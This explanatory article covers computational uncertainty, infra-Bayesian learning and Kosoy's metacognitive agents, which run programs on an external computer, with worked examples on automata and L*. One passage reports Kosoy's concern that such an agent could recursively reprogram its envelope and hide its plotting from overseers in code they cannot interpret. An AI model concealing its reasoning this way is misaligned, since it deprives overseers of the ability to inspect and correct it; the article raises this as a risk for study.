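# Agents that learn about computations by running them on an external computer

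## What does it mean to be uncertain about the result of a computation?

Computational uncertainty is uncertainty about the output of a fully specified computation because one has not carried it out. A person who can define π and knows an algorithm for its digits still does not know the trillionth decimal digit without running the algorithm or asking somebody who has. This matters in the theory of artificial agents because an agent with a computer can reduce such uncertainty by choosing a program, running it, and learning from the output much as it learns from its other observations. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has proposed an agent of this kind. She first called the proposal Turing reinforcement learning and now calls it metacognitive agents. Ideal agents have learning guarantees only because their theory ignores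 the resources that computing uses, and the open question is whether metacognitive agents can have the same guarantees.

Suppose someone offers $10 for correctly naming the trillionth decimal digit of π. The digit is fixed, but an agent that has not computed it has no reason to favour one value over another, and in the digits that people have computed, each value turns up about a tenth of the time. So the agent gives each value probability 1/10, and a guess is worth $1 to it. If it could have the digit computed first, it would be sure of the $10. It should therefore pay up to $9 for the computation and guess if the price is higher.

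### Logical omniscience

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If one statement follows from another, the axioms require it to have at least as high a probability. The trillionth digit of π follows from the definition of π, so an agent that is certain of the definition must also be certain of the digit. The assumption that an agent already believes every consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, find it in almost all formal theories of intelligence. A logically omniscient agent has no reason to run the computation, because it would learn nothing from the output.

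The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed the best-known axioms for personal (subjective) probability, raised the π bet in 1967 as a difficulty for his own theory. He wrote that to comply fully with the theory, a person with money at stake on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether accounting for "the cost of thinking" could repair the theory or would lead to paradox.

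The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He thought the problem was entirely general, since people fail to know many things that follow from what they know. He proposed replacing logical possibility with personal possibility, where a statement is possible for a person until that person knows it is false. Someone may know p and know that p implies q, but not yet have inferred q. On Hacking's account, that person is ignorant but not irrational. The account allows the bettor to assign probability 1/10 to each digit, but it also allows the bettor to assign 1/2 to the digit 7, and it gives no reason to prefer either assignment.

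The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone, with no new evidence from outside. He applied the idea to chess. The rules already determine whether a position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, yet a player who looks a few moves further ahead is right to revise her estimate of the outcome.

Philosophers still disagree about whether omniscience is a fair standard. Lopez-Wild reviews a recent exchange on it in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. Jennifer Carr (2022) defends ideal standards because any relaxed standard must separate the limitations that excuse a thinker, such as a small memory, from those that do not, such as delusional reasoning, and she holds that this line is only a matter of convention. David Thorstad (2024) answers that the line depends on cognitive architecture, meaning the capacities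 of an agent that do not change over time. He accepts that what is rational then varies with an agent's abilities and with how much effort it takes to use them. Lopez-Wild wants a single standard for everybody and proposes to hold agents only to norms that some Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could satisfy. This proposal does not excuse uncertainty in the π bet, because a Turing machine with no limit on its time can compute the trillionth digit. The bettor's excuse is the time and memory the computation takes, which the proposal sets aside.

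### Better and worse guesses about fixed facts

Even when the answer is fixed, some probabilities for it are better than others. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the first digit of 3↑↑↑3, an exponent tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Probably nobody will ever know that digit. But the number is a power of three, and the first digit of a power of three is 1 with frequency log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Someone who needs a quick answer should therefore give the digit a 0.301 probability of being 1, rather than 1/9.

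That number is right only if no quick calculation could improve on it. They make this condition exact by defining an irreducible pattern with probability p as a set of questions where the answer is "yes" with frequency p, both in the whole set and, approximately, in every subset that a program can pick out within the time limit. The permitted deviation shrinks as the number of questions grows, and is larger for longer programs. They prove that one algorithm's probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern, although the algorithm is far too slow to use. (Logical induction, a later theory, goes much further.) On this approach, a probability depends on the time limit as well as the question, and 1/10 for a digit of π is correct as long as no calculation the agent has time to run would do better.

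The output of a deterministic program can be informative to an observer who could not have worked it out with little computation. Classical information theory does not account for this, because applying a fixed function to data never raises its Shannon entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability in bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead measure information relative to a time limit. Among the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, they take the one that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using those probabilities. The program's length is the epiplexity, the structure that the observer can learn, and the expected number of encoding bits is the time-bounded entropy, which is noise to this observer. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a random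 seed of k bits into n bits that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues prove that, if such generators exist, their output has time-bounded entropy close to n for a polynomial-time observer, while its Shannon entropy stays at k. They also trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a fixed update rule. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly on rule 54 while learning a lot of structure, though the programs for the three rules are nearly the same length. The measure applies to random variables, so it covers a single digit of π only as one of a large family of similar questions.

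### Policies, regret and traps

The rest of the subject requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. A guessing game can illustrate most of these terms. In each round, the agent guesses which bit, 0 or 1, a machine is about to show, then sees the bit and earns a reward of 1 if the guess was right.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does after every possible history, such as "guess whatever came last". An *environment* is a rule that determines the probability of each next observation, given the history and the agent's action. "The bits alternate" and "each bit is 1 with probability 0.9" are both environments. A *hypothesis* is an environment that the agent thinks might be the true one, and a *prior* is the agent's initial assignment of probabilities to hypotheses, such as 1/2 to each of these two. If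 the machine then shows 1 twice in a row, the agent rules out the alternating hypothesis and assigns probability 1 to the other.

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a policy chosen with knowledge of the true hypothesis, and a *regret bound* is a limit on that loss. Suppose an agent has 1,024 hypotheses, one of them true, and each fixes the entire stream of bits. The agent guesses each bit by majority vote among the hypotheses that the data have not yet refuted. Every wrong guess refutes at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so after ten wrong guesses only the true one can be left, and the agent makes no more mistakes. If each wrong guess loses one unit of reward, the regret is at most 10, since a policy based on the true hypothesis would make no wrong guesses. In open-ended problems, theorists usually discount future rewards, weighting a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with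 γ a little below 1, and multiply the total by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1. In this setting, an agent can learn a class of hypotheses if its regret under each of them goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

The argument with the 1,024 hypotheses works only if the true stream is one of them, in which case the learning problem is called *realizable*. Otherwise the bound no longer applies, and the agent can predict badly even without an adversary. Suppose the agent considers only coins of some fixed bias, and the machine outputs one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. The agent guesses whichever bit has been more frequent so far, so it is wrong for about the first third of each new block, until the new bit becomes the more frequent one. It is therefore wrong in about a third of all rounds, however long it runs, whereas a rule that guesses the last bit seen is wrong only once per block.

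A wrong guess in this game loses the agent one point, and the next round starts afresh. Suppose instead that the agent must choose between two doors and cannot come back out. It earns 1 in every round from then on behind one door, and 0 behind the other. The bad door is a *trap*, an irreversible transition to a state with permanently lower reward. If the agent also considers the environment with the doors swapped, no policy has low regret in both. An agent that goes left with probability p loses a share 1 − p of the attainable reward in one environment and a share p in the other, so it loses at least half in one of them. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* lists traps as a big open question for both theories. The simplest regret bounds hold only for environments without traps, and planning well in environments with traps is computationally hard in general.

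### AIXI, and why the true world does not fit

The broadest class of hypotheses is the class of all programs. It is used by AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. AIXI's prior gives each program that might be generating its observations a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) describes AIXI's planning as comprehensive search. AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions and observations up to some horizon, weights the sequences by the programs that fit the history, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

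In the guessing game, a prior like this limits how many wrong guesses the agent can make. Suppose the agent always makes the guess with more surviving weight behind it. The total weight starts at no more than 1 (given a suitable way of coding programs), and every wrong guess removes at least half of what is left. The true program, which is ℓ bits long, always keeps its weight of 2^(−ℓ), so the agent makes at most ℓ wrong guesses. If some 500-bit program prints the stream, the agent errs at most 500 times, even if that program takes a million years to print each bit.

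No computable agent can do this. To add up the weights, the agent would have to know which programs will eventually print another bit and which will run forever without printing one. This is Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm solves. The agent also can't remove the programs that run forever beforehand, because no machine can list all and only the programs that return a number on every input. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives a short proof. Given such a list, one could write a program that, on input k, runs the k-th listed program on k and adds one to the result. The new program returns a number on every input, so it should be on the list, but it differs from every program there.

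An agent might settle for a smaller list of streams, one that a single machine can generate. The same trick shows that this list omits a computable stream, the one whose k-th bit is the opposite of the k-th bit of the k-th stream on the list. Hilary Putnam began this line of argument in 1963, and it also applies directly to learners. For any computable guesser, the stream in which every bit is the opposite of its guess is computable, since one can generate it by running the guesser. The guesser gets every bit of this stream wrong. According to Belot's analysis, if some computable learner can come to predict a class of streams, some computable Bayesian can too. But these Bayesians cannot in general become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they see, and they cannot in general use priors that incorporate all their background knowledge.

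A time limit excludes many more worlds from the agent's hypotheses, including ordinary ones. An agent that has one second per step to consult a thousand hypotheses can spend a millisecond on each, on average, so none of them can be a world whose next observation takes a full second to compute. The agent's own behaviour takes a full second to compute, so it has no exact model of any world that contains itself, a copy of itself or a rival of similar size. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described such an agent as "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". She said Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity. They can only work with hypotheses that take little enough computation for them to run, so they assign probability 1 to the world being that easy to compute, although the real world takes more computation.

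### Credal sets and maximin

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, deals with this by allowing a hypothesis to leave some things open. It borrows the *credal set* from the older field of imprecise probability. A credal set is a set of probability distributions for an agent that cannot settle on one. The set is closed and convex, so any weighted average of two members is also a member. Kosoy's example on AXRP amounts to a stream in which half of the bits, say those in even positions, are all 0, while the bits in odd positions can be anything, even uncomputable. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian could not spread probability over the members of the set. Kosoy answered that an average of distributions is itself a single distribution. It gives definite odds for every bit that was supposed to be open, and if the agent can work with it, it again has low complexity.

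An agent without a single distribution has no single expected reward to maximise, so it needs another rule for choosing. One such rule, *maximin*, is to choose the policy whose worst expected reward over the credal set is highest. Suppose the agent believes only that the chance of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.45, and it can decline to guess and receive a certain 0.6 instead. Guessing 0 has an expected reward between 0.55 and 0.7. The worst case, 0.55, is less than 0.6, so a maximin agent declines. A Bayesian who put the chance of a 1 at the midpoint, 0.375, would expect 0.625 from guessing 0 and would guess.

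Regret carries over to this setting, where it is measured against the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis. Realizability becomes a much weaker requirement, because the real world only has to lie inside one of the agent's credal sets, and the agent can learn and exploit the regularities which that set describes. Kosoy and Appel also use a more general object, the infradistribution, which they introduced because updating each member of a credal set separately on new evidence can lead an agent to drop a plan that it was right to make.

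A credal set does not distinguish a bit that no algorithm can produce from one that the agent could have computed for $2. If the odd bits in Kosoy's example encoded digits of π, a maximin agent with only this hypothesis would prepare for the worst case on every one, including those on which it had $10 at stake.

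## How is an agent with its own computer set up?

A maximin agent would not need to prepare for the worst about a digit of π if it could have the digit computed. Kosoy's proposal allows this by dividing the agent into a *core*, the learning algorithm, and an *envelope*, a computer that runs the programs the core chooses and returns their outputs. The core learns from these outputs and from its observations of the world.

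### The 2019 proposal

Kosoy suggested the idea in 2019 in a reply to Abram Demski, who also works on the mathematical theory of agents. In a post on whether sufficiently advanced agents use logic, Demski had argued that an agent that learns only from its rewards can waste data or get stuck, because the actions that look best may reveal little about which actions are best. Reasoning can supply some of the missing information, and the agent can practise reasoning on puzzles it invents, without new data from the world.

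Kosoy replied that one should first decide what the invented puzzles are supposed to achieve. She judges a learning algorithm by the guarantee it satisfies, usually a regret bound, more than by its inner workings. She then sketched a reinforcement learner that is connected to a computer and might satisfy a better guarantee than an ordinary learner with the same resources. She admitted that the idea was half-baked. She called it Turing reinforcement learning because the learner is connected to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

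She changed the name to metacognitive agents in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. The new name refers to the agent's learning about its own computations. She explained that "reinforcement learning" assumes that the agent can learn its environment, and therefore that there are no traps. The old name no longer fitted because by then she hoped that the agent's experience with programs would help it in a world that does contain traps.

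### One cycle of the agent

A variant of the guessing game shows how the parts work together. Each morning a machine displays a whole number n below one trillion. The agent has one second to guess a bit, 0 or 1, and then the machine shows the correct bit for n. The agent earns $10 if it guessed right.

An ordinary agent would only make guesses and see bits. A metacognitive agent also has an internal interface, so each of its actions is a pair (a₀, a₁). The external action a₀, here a guess, goes to the world. The internal action a₁ is a command to the envelope, such as "run program P on the number 41,507 for up to five minutes". Its observations are also pairs (o₀, o₁), where o₀ is what the machine displays and o₁ is what the envelope returns. The set of actions therefore factors as A = A₀ × A₁ and the set of observations as O = O₀ × O₁. Either part of a pair can be empty, so the agent can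 run programs while nothing happens at the machine.

Every run has a time limit. If the program finishes in time, the agent learns its output. Otherwise the agent learns only that the program didn't finish, and it can extend the run or give up. It never observes that a program runs forever, since no finite run could show this.

After each exchange, the agent updates its beliefs about programs and about the world together. Suppose a program P returns a bit for each number. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the machine's bit always equals P's output, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the machine flips a fair coin. The agent hasn't run P on today's number, and it gives each possible output probability 1/2.

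If the agent does not run P, a 1 has probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, so seeing today's bit leaves each hypothesis at probability 1/2. Now suppose the agent runs P beforehand and the output is 1. Its probability that the machine will show a 1 rises from 1/2 to 3/4, with 1/2 coming from the hypothesis about P and 1/4 from the coin hypothesis. If the machine does show a 1, the probability of the hypothesis about P rises to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. If the machine shows a 0, that hypothesis is refuted.

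The agent can also learn about P from the machine. If it has not run P and sees the machine show a 1, its probability that P returns 1 on that number rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Kosoy has pointed out that somebody who follows only the agent's beliefs about the physical world will sometimes see them change when nothing in the world has happened, because the evidence came from a computation.

### Output assignments

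To have beliefs about programs, the agent needs a set of possibilities, which Kosoy calls Γ (gamma). Each point of Γ is an *output assignment*, which assigns an output to every program. With only two programs, each returning one bit, there would be four points: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Exactly one is true. If the agent runs the first program and gets a 1, only (1,0) and (1,1) are left. An agent that already believed the two programs were equivalent would have started with only (0,0) and (1,1), so it would learn both outputs from the same run.

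The false points in Γ, such as an assignment on which a program for multiplying 7 by 8 returns 54, could not have been true under any circumstances. Kosoy calls them "counterpossible". They are in Γ because a bounded agent has not yet ruled them out, much as Hacking's personal possibility includes whatever a person does not yet know to be false.

The agent starts with a prior under which the envelope's answers are consistent, so if a program returns 1 today, it will return 1 on the same input tomorrow. The designer can also add simple rules about how programs work. For example, if program Q runs P and then flips the output bit, the outputs of P and Q always differ. This rule removes two of the four points in the small example.

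Kosoy does not build in the ability to prove theorems about programs from the axioms of arithmetic, because she thinks it would make the algorithm hopelessly slow. More generally, she wants the rules to be weak enough to keep learning computationally feasible, which makes them too weak to single out the true assignment. An agent whose prior contained every consequence of its programs' definitions would be logically omniscient again and have no use for the envelope. Demski gives logic a larger role in his account of reasoning than Kosoy does.

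*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* connects beliefs about Γ to beliefs about the world. In a Bayesian version, the agent has a probability distribution over Γ, together with an environment that depends on which point of Γ is true. The hypothesis that the machine shows P's output is such an environment, because it predicts a 1 today at every point where P returns 1 on today's number, and a 0 at the others.

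Kosoy prefers an infra-Bayesian version, which replaces the single distribution over Γ with an infradistribution, because no algorithm can compute the true assignment. The agent's hypotheses about programs therefore cannot describe that assignment completely, so learning about Γ is never realizable in the ordinary sense. A credal set can describe a regularity among programs without specifying the rest of their outputs.

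### Choosing what to run

Kosoy's original argument for the design was that it uses computing power better. A classical learner allocates its computing power in advance, because its prior either includes a hypothesis or doesn't, and it must have enough to run every hypothesis included. With a thousand hypotheses and one second per step, it has to leave out any hypothesis that takes 0.4 seconds to make a prediction, even if that hypothesis is true.

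A metacognitive agent can include the slow hypothesis, because it can refer to a program without running it. It can consider a thousand hypotheses of the form "this part of the world behaves like program P" and decide at each step which programs are worth running. If the evidence has left only two serious candidates, each needing 0.4 seconds, the agent can run both within the second and ignore the other 998. If the same action is best under every serious candidate, the agent doesn't need to run any of them.

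This weakens the dogmatic belief that Kosoy finds in Bayesian agents, namely that the world takes little computation to predict. "The external world behaves according to program P" is a simple hypothesis even if P would take a million years to run. So as long as the world is computable, the agent has some hypothesis that describes it exactly, apart from uncertainty about what the program outputs. (Kosoy also considers writing the agent's entire prior over the world as a program, called a quoted prior.) But a true hypothesis about a program that the agent cannot run is of little use unless the agent can predict something about the program's output with less computation than running it would take.

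Choosing which programs to run also takes computation, and a core that spent its whole second choosing would be no better off. In 2019 Kosoy expected the agent's flexible use of resources to give it better guarantees than a classical learner with the same computing power, but she had not worked out the details.

### A slow program and a fast one

Soon afterwards, Kosoy gave an example of an agent that learns to act well mostly by running programs. The agent has two hypotheses about the world, H1 and H2, and a mathematical hypothesis M that connects them. Her example has no numbers, but we can take some from the guessing machine.

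Suppose the machine's bit for the number n is the output of a program P1, which takes 10 bits to describe and a minute to run. Another program, P2, computes the same function but takes 1,000 bits to describe and a hundredth of a second to run. The agent does not know any of this at the start. The hypothesis H1, that the machine's bit for n is always P1(n), and the hypothesis H2, that it is always P2(n), are both true.

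H1 is quick to learn. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, programs with 10-bit descriptions. Suppose each takes a minute to run and a wrong program matches the machine's bit about half the time. Each morning's bit eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, so after about ten mornings only P1 is left. Testing the candidates takes the envelope 1,024 minutes on the first day, 512 on the second and so on, for a total of about 34 hours.

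But the agent can't yet profit from what it has learned. It must answer within one second of seeing n, and P1 returns the answer 59 seconds too late. It also can't prepare a table of answers in advance, because running P1 on a trillion numbers would take about 1.9 million years. So it keeps guessing and earns an average of $5 a day.

With H2 the agent could answer in time and earn $10 a day. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs with 1,000-bit descriptions, so by the same reasoning the agent would need about 1,000 mornings, or nearly three years, to identify P2 from the machine's bits alone. Over that time it would earn about $5,000 less than an agent that knew P2 from the start.

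M is the hypothesis that P1(n) = P2(n) for every n. It is about as complex as H2, because stating it requires describing P2, and the agent needs about 1,000 examples to learn it. The agent can produce these examples itself instead of getting them from the machine. It can pick a number, run P1 on it in its idle time, and see which fast programs give the same output. A thousand runs of one minute each take about 17 hours.

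| Hypothesis | Content | Bits to describe | Source of examples | Time to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | The machine's bit is P1(n) | 10 | The machine, one a day | 10 days |
| H2 | The machine's bit is P2(n) | 1,000 | The machine, one a day | 1,000 days |
| M | P1(n) = P2(n) for every n | About 1,000 | Runs of P1, one a minute | 17 hours |

H1 and M together imply H2. If the machine's bit is P1(n), and P1(n) equals P2(n), then the machine's bit is P2(n). The agent can therefore run P2 each morning after about eleven days and answer within the second. It has lost about $55 instead of $5,000.

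In terms of Γ, M restricts which output assignments the agent considers and is not a claim about the machine. The agent could have learned M before the first morning if it already had a reason to study P1. It could then have used P2 as soon as it learned H1.

Demski had this kind of benefit in mind, and his example was chess. An agent may need experience of the world to find out the rules, but once it knows them, he argued, its progress should depend on how long it thinks rather than on how many real games it plays. Kosoy had objected that the agent needs some training to find out the rules. Her example allows for both points, because the agent learns H1 from the world, as it would learn the rules of chess, and M from its own computer, as it would learn to play well.

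She proposed a general requirement based on the example. The agent should learn to exploit any combination of a physical hypothesis H and a mathematical hypothesis M, if it has enough physical observations given the complexity of H and enough program runs given the complexity of M.

The example works only if P1 has a fast equivalent, and some functions have no fast program. P1 also has to be slow but feasible to run, as Kosoy specifies. If it took a year to run, a thousand examples would take a thousand years, and the agent would do better to learn from the machine. The numbers above also cover only the examples needed, not the time needed to search the programs. No computer can check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs one at a time, so the agent needs a class of hypotheses about programs with enough structure for a much faster search. If some wrong programs differ from P2 on only a few inputs, the agent will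 also need more than 1,000 examples to rule them out.

### The envelope as part of the agent

In the guessing game, the agent uses its computer for slow experiments with P1 and for quick answers with P2. Kosoy later described a design that assigns these jobs to separate machines. A Simulator runs computational experiments, a Learner chooses the experiments and studies the results, and a Controller deals with the outside world in real time. During training, the Learner works with the Simulator and has no contact with the outside world. When training ends, the Learner writes a program for the Controller to run. A Learner whose prior already included H1 could find P2 with the Simulator's help and load it into the Controller before the first morning.

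Most of the computing power is in the envelope, so the core may do best to write programs that do much of the thinking. Kosoy expects such a system to learn to make itself a more powerful agent by programming its envelope, and then to reprogram the envelope even better. She raised this in a discussion of AI systems that might hide their thoughts from overseers. Even if overseers could read the core's reasoning, they might see only that it had decided to run a certain program for some abstract reason, while the plotting took place inside the program, in code they could not interpret.

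A metacognitive agent's policy covers its commands to the envelope as well as its actions in the world. Two agents can therefore make the same guesses every morning and still have different policies, because they run different programs in between. Researchers who try to infer such an agent's goals need more than its outward behaviour. Kosoy suggests that the policy in a sense reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts", and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* speculates that the model might also apply to conscious reasoning in humans.

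A full description must therefore specify both what the core does and how the envelope responds to commands. Kosoy adds that the envelope's computing power becomes a characteristic of the agent's intelligence, and that a natural way to measure it would be useful. In the guessing game, an agent with the same core but an envelope 200 times as fast could run P1 in 0.3 seconds. It would start earning $10 a day as soon as it learned H1, and would never need to look for P2.

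## How can the agent predict programs it has not run?

Even with a fast envelope, an agent can run only a small share of the programs that matter to it. In the guessing game, about a thousand runs of P1 were enough only because the agent learned a pattern from them, M, that covered all the other numbers. A computer is much less useful to an agent that has no hypotheses about patterns across programs. If such an agent gives every output assignment in Γ the same probability, after a thousand runs it knows a thousand outputs and still gives each value of the next bit probability 1/2.

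### Leaving some outputs open

The most ambitious hypothesis would give the output of every program, but no algorithm can compute all of these outputs correctly. As in Putnam's argument about streams, a program can run the algorithm on its own code and then return something else. Using probabilities does not avoid the problem, because a program can compute the probability that a given distribution assigns to each of its two possible outputs and then return the less likely one. The distribution therefore gives the true output a probability of at most 1/2. There are infinitely many programs like this, since adding a comment to the code makes a new one.

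A credal set can leave the outputs of these programs unspecified. The hypothesis M becomes the set of all distributions over Γ under which P1 and P2 always have the same output, with no restriction on any other program. Kosoy counts such a hypothesis as true if at least one distribution in the set fits the true assignment, meaning roughly that no quick test could tell the true assignment from a random draw from that distribution. A maximin agent that believes M can rely on P2 to match P1 and plan for the worst case on all other programs.

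The set of all distributions over Γ is also a true hypothesis, but it is useless because it rules nothing out. The agent needs hypotheses that settle many outputs, and it must be able to find them in a manageable number of runs, so it cannot use very general classes. Suppose a learner sees a function's inputs and outputs one after another and keeps revising its guess about the function. It learns the function "in the limit" if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can do this for every function that a computer can calculate on all inputs. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, show that an algorithm can do it if the learner also sees a rough upper limit on how long each calculation took, which an envelope could report. But the last wrong guess may come arbitrarily late. They also prove that even for functions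 computable in linear time, a polynomial amount of data is not always enough to identify the function, however helpful the examples are.

### Tree automata

Kosoy therefore looks to automata, which are much weaker than programs in general and much easier to learn. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state according to a table. This suits observations that arrive in sequence, but the code of a program usually forms a tree, with each operation above the expressions it applies to.

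A bottom-up tree automaton can read such a tree. It gives each leaf a state, then works upwards, using a table for each operation to get the state of an expression from the states of its parts. The state at the top determines its prediction.

Suppose the programs are expressions built from 1, + and ×, and the agent wants to know the remainder when it divides an expression's value by 3. Three states are enough, one for each remainder. The leaf 1 has state 1, and these are the tables for the two operations:

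| + | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

| × | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the expression (1 + 1) × ((1 + 1) + (1 + 1)), each 1 + 1 has state 2. The sum on the right combines 2 and 2, which gives state 1, and the product combines 2 and 1, which gives state 2. The expression equals 8, which does leave remainder 2 when divided by 3.

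The same eighteen entries predict the remainder of all of the roughly 2.5 million expressions with ten 1s. They also work for expressions that would take a lot of computation to evaluate. The product of 500,000 copies of (1 + 1) has about 150,000 digits, but the automaton never has to store anything larger than a 2. If the programs return their full values, the tables determine only the remainder of each value and don't determine the rest of the value, so this hypothesis is a credal set.

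The tables work because the remainder of a sum or product depends only on the remainders of its parts. More generally, two expressions can share a state if replacing one with the other inside a larger expression never changes the output being predicted. The smallest automaton has one state for each group of interchangeable expressions. *Learning Algorithms*, Björklund, Björklund and Martens's survey of how to learn automata, describes this fact, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, as the basis of many learning methods. The theorem also implies that no finite automaton can tell whether an expression's value is prime. For any two different values, adding some number to both makes the smaller one prime and the larger one composite, so every value would need its own state.

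### Repeated subroutines and too many states

Kosoy has pointed out two weaknesses of tree automata. One is that a probabilistic tree automaton picks the state of each leaf at random and independently, even when the leaves are copies of the same subroutine. Suppose expressions can also contain a slow subroutine r, and the agent gives each possible remainder of r when divided by 3 a probability of 1/3. In r + r + r, the automaton picks a separate remainder for each r, so it gives the total a 1/3 chance of being divisible by 3. But all three leaves have the same value, so the total is three times a whole number and is certainly divisible by 3.

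The other weakness is that an automaton can become very large. Checking whether a value is divisible by a prime p takes an automaton with p states, so separate automata for the first ten primes have 129 states in total. A single automaton that checks all ten conditions must track every combination of remainders, which takes 6,469,693,230 states. Its table for addition alone would have more than 10¹⁹ entries.

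In 2023 Kosoy sketched a language called string machines that is meant to fix both problems. A string machine is a diagram of transducers, which are automata that write output as they read, connected by wires so that one's output can be another's input. Ten small automata can then stay separate, with an eleventh component that outputs yes if all ten do. To handle repeated subroutines, the components draw their random bits from a common source, and identical subroutines get identical bits, so every copy of r has the same remainder.

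The language also has a component called the meta-vertex, which takes a diagram as input and runs it. A string machine can use it to build another string machine while reading its input, and then run it. Without restrictions, such machines could simulate any Turing machine, and predicting a program could be as hard as running it. Kosoy therefore suggests assigning diagrams to numbered levels, so that a meta-vertex can only run diagrams from a lower level.

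*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Çataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) proved the first theorems about the language. The theorems cover only machines without randomness, so they do not yet apply to the treatment of repeated subroutines. The paper shows that, for a fixed diagram of finite-state transducers that has no meta-vertex and meets a condition limiting copying, the total length of what the transducers read grows at most linearly with the length of the input. Given how long a single transducer takes, this limits the running time of the whole machine.

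The limit does not hold if the diagram grows. A chain of 30 transducers that each double their input would turn one symbol into about a billion. This matters for the meta-vertex because a machine might build a chain as long as its input. Çataltepe and Kosoy prove that growth stays polynomial in the chain's length under three conditions: no transducer multiplies its input by more than a fixed factor, each adds only a polynomial amount of new material, and the number of transducers that multiply at all grows only logarithmically with the chain's length. In a chain of 1,000 transducers, for example, about ten could double their input, making it 1,024 times as long.

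Çataltepe and Kosoy know less about which patterns the machines can recognise. They conjecture, with a sketch of a proof, that finite-state string machines without a meta-vertex recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that an ordinary finite automaton can recognise. If so, the advantage of these machines over ordinary automata is that their descriptions are shorter. They also construct a machine with one level of meta that recognises palindromes, which no finite automaton can do. For each letter of the string, the machine builds a small transducer that checks whether its input starts with that letter and, if so, removes it. It then runs the original string through these transducers in reverse order. The string "abb" fails because the first transducer checks for a b and the string starts with an a. A palindrome passes every check and ends up empty.

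String machines with a limited number of meta levels appear to recognise some languages that are not context-free, although Çataltepe and Kosoy think it likely that they recognise only context-free languages, which include balanced brackets and other nested patterns. A machine can recognise strings that consist of a word, a marker and the same word again if it builds its tests only from the part of the string before the marker, arranges them in the original order, and feeds them the part after the marker. These strings are a standard example of a language that is not context-free. It therefore remains unclear how much string machines can express, and how much computation it takes to evaluate them once they include a meta-vertex.

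### Learning an automaton by asking questions

An agent also has to find the right automaton. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that can learn any finite automaton by asking two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner chooses an input and asks whether the unknown automaton outputs yes or no for it. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton. The reply either confirms the proposal or gives a counterexample, an input on which the proposal is wrong.

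For an example, take a program that starts with the number 0 and follows a string of instructions, where i means "add one" and d means "double". It answers yes if the final number is divisible by 3. The learner does not know any of this, and only sees strings and answers. L* works as follows:

1. Keep a table in which the rows and columns are strings, and each cell holds the answer for the row's string followed by the column's. At the start, the only row and the only column are the empty string.
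2. Extend each row by each possible letter, and query these strings too. If the answers for an extended string match no existing row, make it a row.
3. If two rows have the same answers, but adding the same letter to both leads to different answers, add a column that separates them.
4. When steps 2 and 3 no longer apply, treat each distinct pattern of answers as a state, and propose the resulting automaton in an equivalence query.
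5. If the reply is a counterexample, add it and all of its beginnings as rows, and return to step 2.

In the example, the empty string gets a yes (0 is divisible by 3), i gets a no, and d gets a yes. No existing row matches i, so i becomes a new row. The strings ii and id both get a no, which matches i. The learner now has two states and proposes an automaton that answers yes only if the string contains no i.

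Suppose the reply is the counterexample iii, which leads to the number 3. The learner adds ii and iii as rows. Now i and ii both have the answer no, but another i turns them into ii, a no, and iii, a yes. So the learner adds the column i, and the table separates the three remainders:

| Row | Answer | Answer after another i | What the state means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | yes | no | Remainder 0 |
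| i | no | no | Remainder 1 |
| ii | no | yes | Remainder 2 |
| iii | yes | no | Remainder 0 |

The learner's next proposal is correct. It has now made 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries, and it has discovered remainders without any prior knowledge of arithmetic.

L* never creates more states than it needs, because two rows with different answers correspond to different states of the true automaton. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, so an automaton with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. For an alphabet of k letters and counterexamples of at most m letters, *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives an upper bound on the number of membership queries that is proportional to kn²m.

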